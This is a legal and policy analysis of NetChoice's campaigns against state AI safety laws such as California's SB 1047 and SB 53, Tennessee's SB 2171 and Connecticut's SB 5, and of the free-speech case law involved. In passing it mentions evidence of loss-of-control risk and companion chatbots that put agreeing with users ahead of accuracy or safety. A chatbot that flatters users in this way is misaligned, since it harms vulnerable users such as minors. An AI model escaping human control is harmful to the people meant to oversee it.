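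The signatories had some support from her co-author Harish Tayyar Madabushi, who thought it premature to regulate based on perceived existential threats. But SB 1047 covered harms that did not threaten humanity's existence, such as a cyberattack causing $500 million in damage. The release also described such models as "highly unlikely to gain complex reasoning skills", a prediction that has since proved wrong.

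Senator Scott Wiener's evidence addressed the right question, though much of it was expert opinion. In his August letter, he noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both identified weapons capabilities as a potential threat from their own models. He also quoted Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who expected that advanced models would soon be able to create novel pathogens. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, endorsed the bill. *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, from Wiener's office, reproduces a statement in which Hinton argued that nobody, himself included, had predicted how far AI would progress, and that the risks called for "legislation with real teeth".

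Stronger evidence came in June 2025 from a working group that Newsom had convened after the veto. One of its leaders, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had opposed SB 1047, so it was hard to dismiss the group as supporters of the bill. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, quotes the group's final report, which found that evidence of models adding to the weapons risk from novices had grown since the March draft, as had evidence for concerns about loss of control. The report also said that the companies' own reporting showed "concerning capability jumps across threat categories". This evidence does not amount to a mass-casualty attack, but it meant that "entirely theoretical" was no longer a fair description.

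### Cloud prices and California's lead

The signatories' most technical complaint was about the $100 million threshold. The bill measured training costs by the "average market prices of cloud compute", but large customers negotiate private rates and discounts, so an average is hard to establish. The signatories concluded that developers would be "subject to regulatory whim", because a state agency could revise the definition of a covered model.

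They were right about the market but wrong about the agency's role. Under the final text, the developer estimated the training cost, and the estimate only had to be reasonable. From 2027 the agency would update the computing threshold, but it could not change the $100 million cost threshold, which was adjusted only for inflation. A newly trained model that cost less than that would stay outside the bill however low the agency set the computing threshold. Uncertainty about prices would have mattered for models close to the cost threshold. It might also have complicated penalties, since the bill based those on average prices too, without mentioning the developer's estimate.

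The broader prediction was that California would lose its lead in AI. NetChoice warned in its article that research and investment would leave the state. Wiener replied that leaving would not help, because the bill applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever it was based. He added that opponents had made the same prediction about the state's privacy law and had been wrong. His reply answers the relocation argument well, but it does not show that compliance would be cheap or that investors would ignore the added risk. Neither side offered an estimate of the cost.

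The letter was also right about CalCompute, a smaller matter. Supporters presented this public computing cluster for researchers and startups as a benefit of the bill, but the final text only set up a consortium to plan it, and only if the legislature provided the money.

### Newsom's reasons

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, nine days after Szabo's last day at NetChoice. NetChoice got the veto it had asked for, but Newsom's reasons were mostly different from its own. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) disagreed with "those who say there's no problem here to solve". He agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and thought the state might have to act alone if Congress did not act.

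Newsom's main objection was that the bill regulated models by size. He argued that smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous, so a law limited to the largest could give the public "a false sense of security". The joint letter did not make this argument, but the California Chamber of Commerce did three weeks before the veto, in a letter also signed by CCIA, NetChoice's usual co-plaintiff. The argument supports covering more models, which NetChoice did not want.

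Newsom's veto message overlapped in part with the opponents' arguments. He worried about curtailing innovation and, like NetChoice's article, called AI "a technology still in its infancy", though the phrase is too common to show influence. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting. That resembles the signatories' preference for regulating use, but Newsom was concerned about the risks of deploying a system, while they wanted to punish people who misuse one. Wiener complained, accurately, that the message faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough.

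### SB 53

A year later, on 29 September 2025, Newsom signed Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. *Governing Frontier AI* (Tran, 2025) called it the first US state law aimed specifically at advanced AI systems, and EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup* describes it as a pared-down SB 1047.

The new law keeps the 10^26 threshold and puts its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. As the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) explains, these companies must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and summarize their risk assessments when they release a new model. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also protects whistleblowers.

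SB 53 does not set a standard of care that a developer's safety measures must meet. The legislature also removed a requirement for independent audits and capped penalties at $1 million per violation. According to Senator Scott Wiener's office, the law imposes no new liability for harms caused by AI systems. It still does more than require disclosure, because a large developer can face a penalty for breaking the safety commitments it chose and published in its framework.

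This addressed the complaints about liability better than it addressed Newsom's objection. SB 53 still applies only to the largest models, and its revenue test further limits which developers have the main duties. CCIA and two other business groups objected to this, and pointed out that Newsom's own working group had cautioned against thresholds based on developer size. Newsom signed the bill anyway, which suggests that the burden on companies had mattered more to him in 2024 than his veto message implied.

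NetChoice appears to have taken no public position on SB 53. The committee's list of opponents from September 2025 includes two of NetChoice's co-signers from the year before, Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, but not NetChoice. CCIA opposed the bill unless amended. NetChoice's silence is a little surprising, since SB 53 also regulates developers rather than people who misuse their models. Perhaps the bill had become mild enough that NetChoice gave priority to opposing others. On the day Newsom signed SB 53, NetChoice asked him to veto five other bills, according to the Daily Journal's *Tech groups press Newsom to veto more AI and social media bills* (2025). Lilly (2025), in *One Big Beautiful Veto Request*, wrote on NetChoice's behalf that recent California bills would "undermine free expression", an objection NetChoice did not raise in its campaign against SB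 1047.

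## The free-speech case against AI laws since Szabo left

Since Szabo left, NetChoice has regularly argued against state AI bills on free-speech grounds, which it did not do in its campaign against SB 1047. Szabo appears not to have been involved in this. Amy Bos, the group's vice president of government affairs, and Patrick Hedger, its director of policy, signed its main AI testimony of 2026. Marchese and Paul Taske, another lawyer at the litigation center, handle the court cases.

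### Safety plans as compelled speech

Bos set out the compelled-speech argument most fully on 23 March 2026, in testimony against Tennessee's SB 2171. According to NetChoice (2026), the bill would make large frontier developers and large chatbot providers write, implement and publish safety plans, summaries of their risk assessments and the results of outside evaluations. Bos called these requirements "mandates to speak". She argued that such plans express judgments rather than plain facts, and that courts have reviewed compelled disclosures of that kind more strictly since the Supreme Court's 2018 decision in *NIFLA v. Becerra*.

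The first premise is sound for publication requirements. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, agree that a government regulates a company's speech when it compels the company to publish information about its products. But carrying out a safety plan is not speech, so a court could strike down the duty to publish and leave the duty to take precautions in place.

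To support the second premise, Bos pointed to plans describing how a company "defines and assesses thresholds" for catastrophic risk and organizes its internal governance. Choosing a threshold takes judgment, but which threshold a company uses is a fact, and a customer could want to know it. The premise is stronger when the state requires a company to form an opinion it would not otherwise have formed, such as how likely its chatbot is to harm a child.

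The third premise overstates *NIFLA*. California had required crisis pregnancy centers, which oppose abortion, to post notices about services that included state-funded abortions. The Supreme Court held that the lenient *Zauderer* rule did not cover those notices because abortion is a controversial topic. The Court did not discuss corporate methodology or governance, and it said it did not question purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products. Lower courts, especially the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, have since extended the decision.

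### How far the Zauderer rule reaches

Tennessee's best reply is that a safety plan is a factual disclosure about a product, so *Zauderer* should govern it. This depends first on whether the plan is commercial speech, a category that includes advertising and, in some courts, other information that helps customers choose a product. If the plan isn't commercial speech, strict scrutiny usually applies. Even if it is, a court may apply the *Central Hudson* test, the form of intermediate scrutiny for commercial speech, instead of *Zauderer*.

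Two Ninth Circuit rulings from 2024 help NetChoice. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the court blocked a California law that made social media companies report how they moderated categories such as hate speech, racism and misinformation. It applied strict scrutiny because the reports forced companies to take positions on politically fraught subjects. However, it suggested a state could require companies to disclose their existing policies. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the court blocked a requirement that online businesses report on the risks their services posed to children, because the businesses would have to "opine on" children's exposure to harmful content.

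The second ruling threatens SB 2171 more than the first does. Whether a model could help someone build a weapon is disputed, but it is not a political controversy as hate speech is. But the bill's child safety plans would require chatbot providers to assess how their products' words might harm minors, a requirement similar to the one in *NetChoice v. Bonta*. Bos nonetheless took her examples of compelled judgment from the provisions on catastrophic risk.

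The first ruling on an AI disclosure law favored the state. California's AB 2013 requires developers to post a "high-level summary" of their training data, covering 12 topics such as its sources, its size and whether it includes copyrighted material. Elon Musk's company xAI brought an as-applied challenge, but Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law in a March 2026 decision, excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). He found that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people compare models.

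Bernal thought the summaries might well meet the *Zauderer* standard, but applied the stricter *Central Hudson* test because the Supreme Court has rarely used *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. He found that xAI had not shown it would probably win even under *Central Hudson*, though he saw "a distinct possibility" that it eventually would. On 18 November, xAI asked the Ninth Circuit to reverse him, and Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, found no decision ten days later. LawAI, a legal research institute, warns that xAI's proposal to limit *Zauderer* to disclosures that prevent deception in advertising, or to speech proposing a sale, would put many AI transparency rules in doubt.

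A list of data sources is much closer to plain fact than a safety plan. The nearest appellate parallel to a safety plan comes from climate law. On 9 November 2026 the Ninth Circuit let California require large companies to report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. But according to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the court held that California probably violated the First Amendment by requiring companies to report emissions from elsewhere in their supply chains or publish reports on their climate-related financial risks. The ruling supports NetChoice's distinction between measurements and assessments, and it leaves SB 53's published risk summaries open to challenge in California.

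None of these rulings binds Tennessee, which is in the Sixth Circuit. That court has read *Zauderer* more generously, and relied on it in 2012 to uphold federal cigarette warnings. NetChoice's argument is therefore serious in California but less promising in Tennessee, where Bos made it.

Bos also argued that published child safety plans would help people sue. Only the attorney general could enforce the bill, but a grieving family's lawyers could use a company's plan to show what the company knew and had promised. She wrote that such a company "has effectively written the plaintiff's complaint for them". This is plausible, though a family that can prove a company ignored its own safety plan seems to have good reason to sue.

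On 6 April Bos testified against the bill again, before a second Senate committee. She gave the example of a Nashville health care startup with a dozen employees and $3 million in funding, which she said would have to hire auditors and draft catastrophic risk assessments (NetChoice, 2026). That is hard to reconcile with her earlier testimony that the chatbot provisions applied only above a revenue and user threshold. Both times she cited Newsom's veto of SB 1047 as a lesson for Tennessee without mentioning SB 53, the safety disclosure law he signed a year later.

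### Audits in Illinois

Bos opposed Illinois's SB 315, which had reached a House committee by 26 May 2026, without using the First Amendment. The bill would require large frontier developers to hire independent auditors every year from January 2028. NetChoice (2026) objected that nobody had established auditing standards or a way to certify auditors for frontier safety, while companies would face penalties of up to $3 million. It asked legislators to remove the audit requirement or first commission a study of whether the necessary auditors existed.

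This is a better argument than most that NetChoice made against SB 1047, because it identifies a duty that companies might be unable to perform. The state could fix the problem by adopting standards or delaying the deadline. Bos conceded that qualified auditors might eventually emerge, and a legal requirement would create demand for them.

Her second complaint was that the bill banned releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable" catastrophic risk but set no numerical threshold. She asked whether a 0.1 percent chance would be reasonable. Negligence law has never set such thresholds either, and companies have long had to make decisions under it.

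### Chatbots and factual accuracy

The argument is different when a bill limits what an AI system may tell its users. California's AB 1064 would have barred companies from offering minors companion chatbots, which simulate a continuing personal relationship with the user, unless the chatbots met certain conditions, including one on factual accuracy. In the September 2025 letter asking Newsom to veto the bill, Lilly objected that the state would have to decide what was true, and that chatbots could no longer express religious and other beliefs that nobody can fact-check. He also predicted that companies would stop offering children educational and mental health tools.

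Newsom vetoed AB 1064 on 13 October 2025. His reason, which was close to Lilly's practical point, was that the restrictions were so broad they might amount to a total ban for minors. He did not base the veto on the First Amendment, and the same day he signed SB 243, a milder law on companion chatbots.

Connecticut's SB 5, which Hedger opposed on 3 March 2026, had a similar provision. It would prohibit offering minors AI companions that could foreseeably put agreeing with the user ahead of factual accuracy or the user's safety. NetChoice (2026) called this a content-based restriction that triggers strict scrutiny. Hedger then argued that the state would be dictating truth, but he quoted the provision without the words "or the user's safety". The omission helps his case, because it is easier to defend stopping a chatbot from humoring a suicidal teenager than stopping it from agreeing with a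 teenager who is mistaken. The accuracy half is still vulnerable, because an official could hardly enforce it without deciding which of a chatbot's statements were accurate.

Hedger also objected that operators would have to check users' ages or face private lawsuits and penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. The rest of his testimony was close to Szabo's. He cited an advisory from Connecticut's attorney general to argue that the state's consumer protection, privacy and discrimination laws already covered AI.

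### Whether a chatbot's output is speech

Hedger relied on *Moody* to extend the free-speech argument from social media to AI. He reasoned that if government cannot dictate what a newspaper prints or a platform hosts, it cannot dictate what an AI system tells its users. *Moody* does not settle this, because it concerned companies selecting posts that people had written, and four justices questioned how far its protection extends even to moderation by AI.

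The first court to consider whether a chatbot's output is speech did not decide the question. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son formed an attachment to one of its chatbots and killed himself. The company argued that the First Amendment barred her claims. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of them proceed and wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. But she allowed the company to invoke its users' right to receive speech. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*, Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, called the ruling a "punt". The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so an appeals court will not review the ruling.

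A developer can argue that it trains its model to follow written rules about tone and content, as Facebook's algorithm follows Facebook's content standards. Hedger weakened that argument in the same testimony when he argued that SB 5 was too vague. He said that AI systems respond dynamically to unpredictable inputs, so operators cannot know in advance whether their products will break its rules. It is harder to call a sentence the operator's editorial choice if the operator could not foresee it. NetChoice would do better to rely on users' right to receive information, since that right does not require a human author for every sentence.

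### The court record since *Moody*

NetChoice's clearest wins have been against laws that dictate a message. A federal judge blocked Colorado's law requiring social media platforms to show mental health warnings, and NetChoice cited that order when it sued New York over a similar law, according to Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law*. These cases help only a little in challenging laws that require AI safety plans, because a company writes its own plan. Foster (2026), in *NetChoice Sues New York*, described the New York warnings as "state-scripted".

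Trial judges have also blocked several laws that restrict minors' use of social media or regulate its design. One enjoined Virginia's default limit of one hour a day for users under 16. Another enjoined Arkansas's Act 901, which penalized platforms for features that they should have known would lead users to harms such as suicide or eating disorders. NetChoice can use that order to argue against AI bills with similar standards. NetChoice later announced an injunction against a second Arkansas law, Act 900. In December 2025 a judge ruled against Louisiana's restrictions on minors' accounts. Law360's *NetChoice v. Murrill et al* reports that NetChoice dropped an expert witness in that case after the state alleged that the expert's report contained quotations and citations fabricated by AI.

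Higher courts have been less receptive. In August 2025 the Supreme Court declined to block Mississippi's law requiring age checks and parental consent while the case continued. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional but that NetChoice had not shown that the balance of harms justified emergency relief. In June 2026 the Sixth Circuit ruled for Ohio on its parental consent law. In *Moral Panic Beats First Amendment*, a post on the blog Techdirt, Masnick (2026) harshly criticizes the ruling and attributes it to a "moral panic" over social media. He also connects it to the Supreme Court's 2025 decision allowing Texas to require age checks on pornography sites. NetChoice is preparing to ask the Supreme Court to review the Ohio ruling, according to MediaPost's *NetChoice To SCOTUS* (2026).

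The Ohio loss undercuts Hedger's testimony in Connecticut. He had listed Ohio among three states where NetChoice had won permanent injunctions, to warn that SB 5 would be blocked too. His section on age checks also did not mention the Texas decision, and it relied on a 2023 trial court order that the Ninth Circuit had partly vacated in 2024.

For AI, the most significant defeat concerns California's SB 976, which restricts personalized feeds for minors. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Giants Sue California Over Social Media Access Law* reports that the Ninth Circuit found NetChoice had failed to show that algorithmic feeds are protected expression. The court treated the issue, which Kagan had set aside in her footnote, as a factual question that depends on how each feed works. Google, Meta and TikTok then sued in their own names, as Barrett had advised companies to do, but Law360's *Google,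 Meta, Tiktok Still Subject To Calif. Feed Algorithm Law* reports that a judge declined to block the law for them too. A company that has trouble proving its own feed is expressive may also have trouble proving the same of a chatbot whose answers depend on each user's prompts.

NetChoice kept suing through the autumn of 2026. It challenged California's warning labels in October and New York's on 13 November. It also sued Indiana over a law restricting social media for children under 16. That law will take effect in January 2027, according to Focal News' *NetChoice Sues Indiana Over Social Media Restrictions for Minors* (2026). On 24 November NetChoice filed two more suits, against New York's limits on addictive feeds and Vermont's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act. *NetChoice sues Vermont over age code law* (Sugue, 2026) reports NetChoice's complaint that Vermont requires "proportionate" age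 checks without clearly defining them.

None of these suits targets a law specifically about AI, and NetChoice appears not to have brought one that does. The cases listed on its website in November 2026 mostly concern social media, warning labels, age checks and online marketplaces. NetChoice has apparently not challenged California's companion chatbot law, which took effect in January. It has supported other parties' AI cases with amicus briefs, which outsiders file to advise a judge. In March 2025 it filed one against AB 2655, a California law that made platforms remove or label election deepfakes (NetChoice, 2025). The judge struck the law down that August under Section 230 and did not decide the free-speech claim.

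The possibility of a suit can influence legislators anyway. Megan Iorio of EPIC argued in *NetChoice Destined to Lose New Lawsuits Against Vermont Age-Appropriate Design Code* that NetChoice's influence "stems from its threats to sue lawmakers". Hedger's warning that SB 5 would expose Connecticut to "the same litigation risk and the same outcomes" fits that description.

### President Trump's order

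On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. It directed the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge those laws, and the Commerce Department to identify the most objectionable ones. NetChoice applauded the order. Bos then warned Tennessee that SB 2171 was "exactly the type of law" the order was meant to flag and that the Justice Department might sue.

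This is in tension with Szabo's testimony that new federal AI law must come from Congress. NetChoice's best defense is that Trump's order creates no duties for companies, whereas Biden's required developers to report on their most powerful models. An order to go to court also leaves the decision to judges. In comments to the Federal Trade Commission on 31 July 2026, Hedger also acknowledged limits on presidential power. The order had directed the commission to explain when federal law preempts, or displaces, state laws that require changes to an AI model's truthful outputs. NetChoice (2026) replied that a policy statement cannot displace state law and that a company relying on one would have no viable defense. Hedger asked the commission to recommend a preemption law to Congress, as Szabo's view required. He added that the First Amendment binds the commission as strictly as it binds the states,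 and that "accuracy" is no more workable as a federal standard for AI than as a state one.

The defense fits Hedger's comments better than Bos's testimony. Bos told Tennessee that its bill conflicted with "clear federal policy", as if the president's preferences were a legal obstacle to a state law. Four months later, Hedger explained why they are not.

The Justice Department's first case under the new policy did not test the free-speech argument either. In April 2026 it joined a suit by xAI, a NetChoice member, against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. xAI had raised the First Amendment among other claims, but the department stressed equal protection in its announcement of the case, and Hedger noted that the department had not argued preemption. The parties asked the court to pause the case because legislators might change the law. Colorado then replaced the law with a milder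 one.

### Transparency and accountability

Szabo had told Congress that companies should be transparent about their use of AI, but the disclosure he favored was largely voluntary and mostly meant telling consumers when AI affects them. NetChoice now opposes bills that would make companies publish safety information, which contradicts his position less than it may seem. NetChoice has not abandoned the idea of consumer disclosure. Hedger told the commission that the business offering an AI product to the public "owes the public a disclosure", though he thought the developer of the underlying model only needed to give technical documentation to its business customers.

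But Bos's argument about lawsuits would apply to voluntary disclosure too. A company that followed Szabo's advice and published how it handles risks to children would give plaintiffs the same evidence as one that published under SB 2171. Her argument also conflicts with Szabo's principle of accountability, which relied on existing liability rules. Bos objected to SB 2171 partly because it "makes existing tort liability easier to establish". If lawmakers are to rely mainly on existing law, as Szabo told Congress, injured people need evidence to use it.
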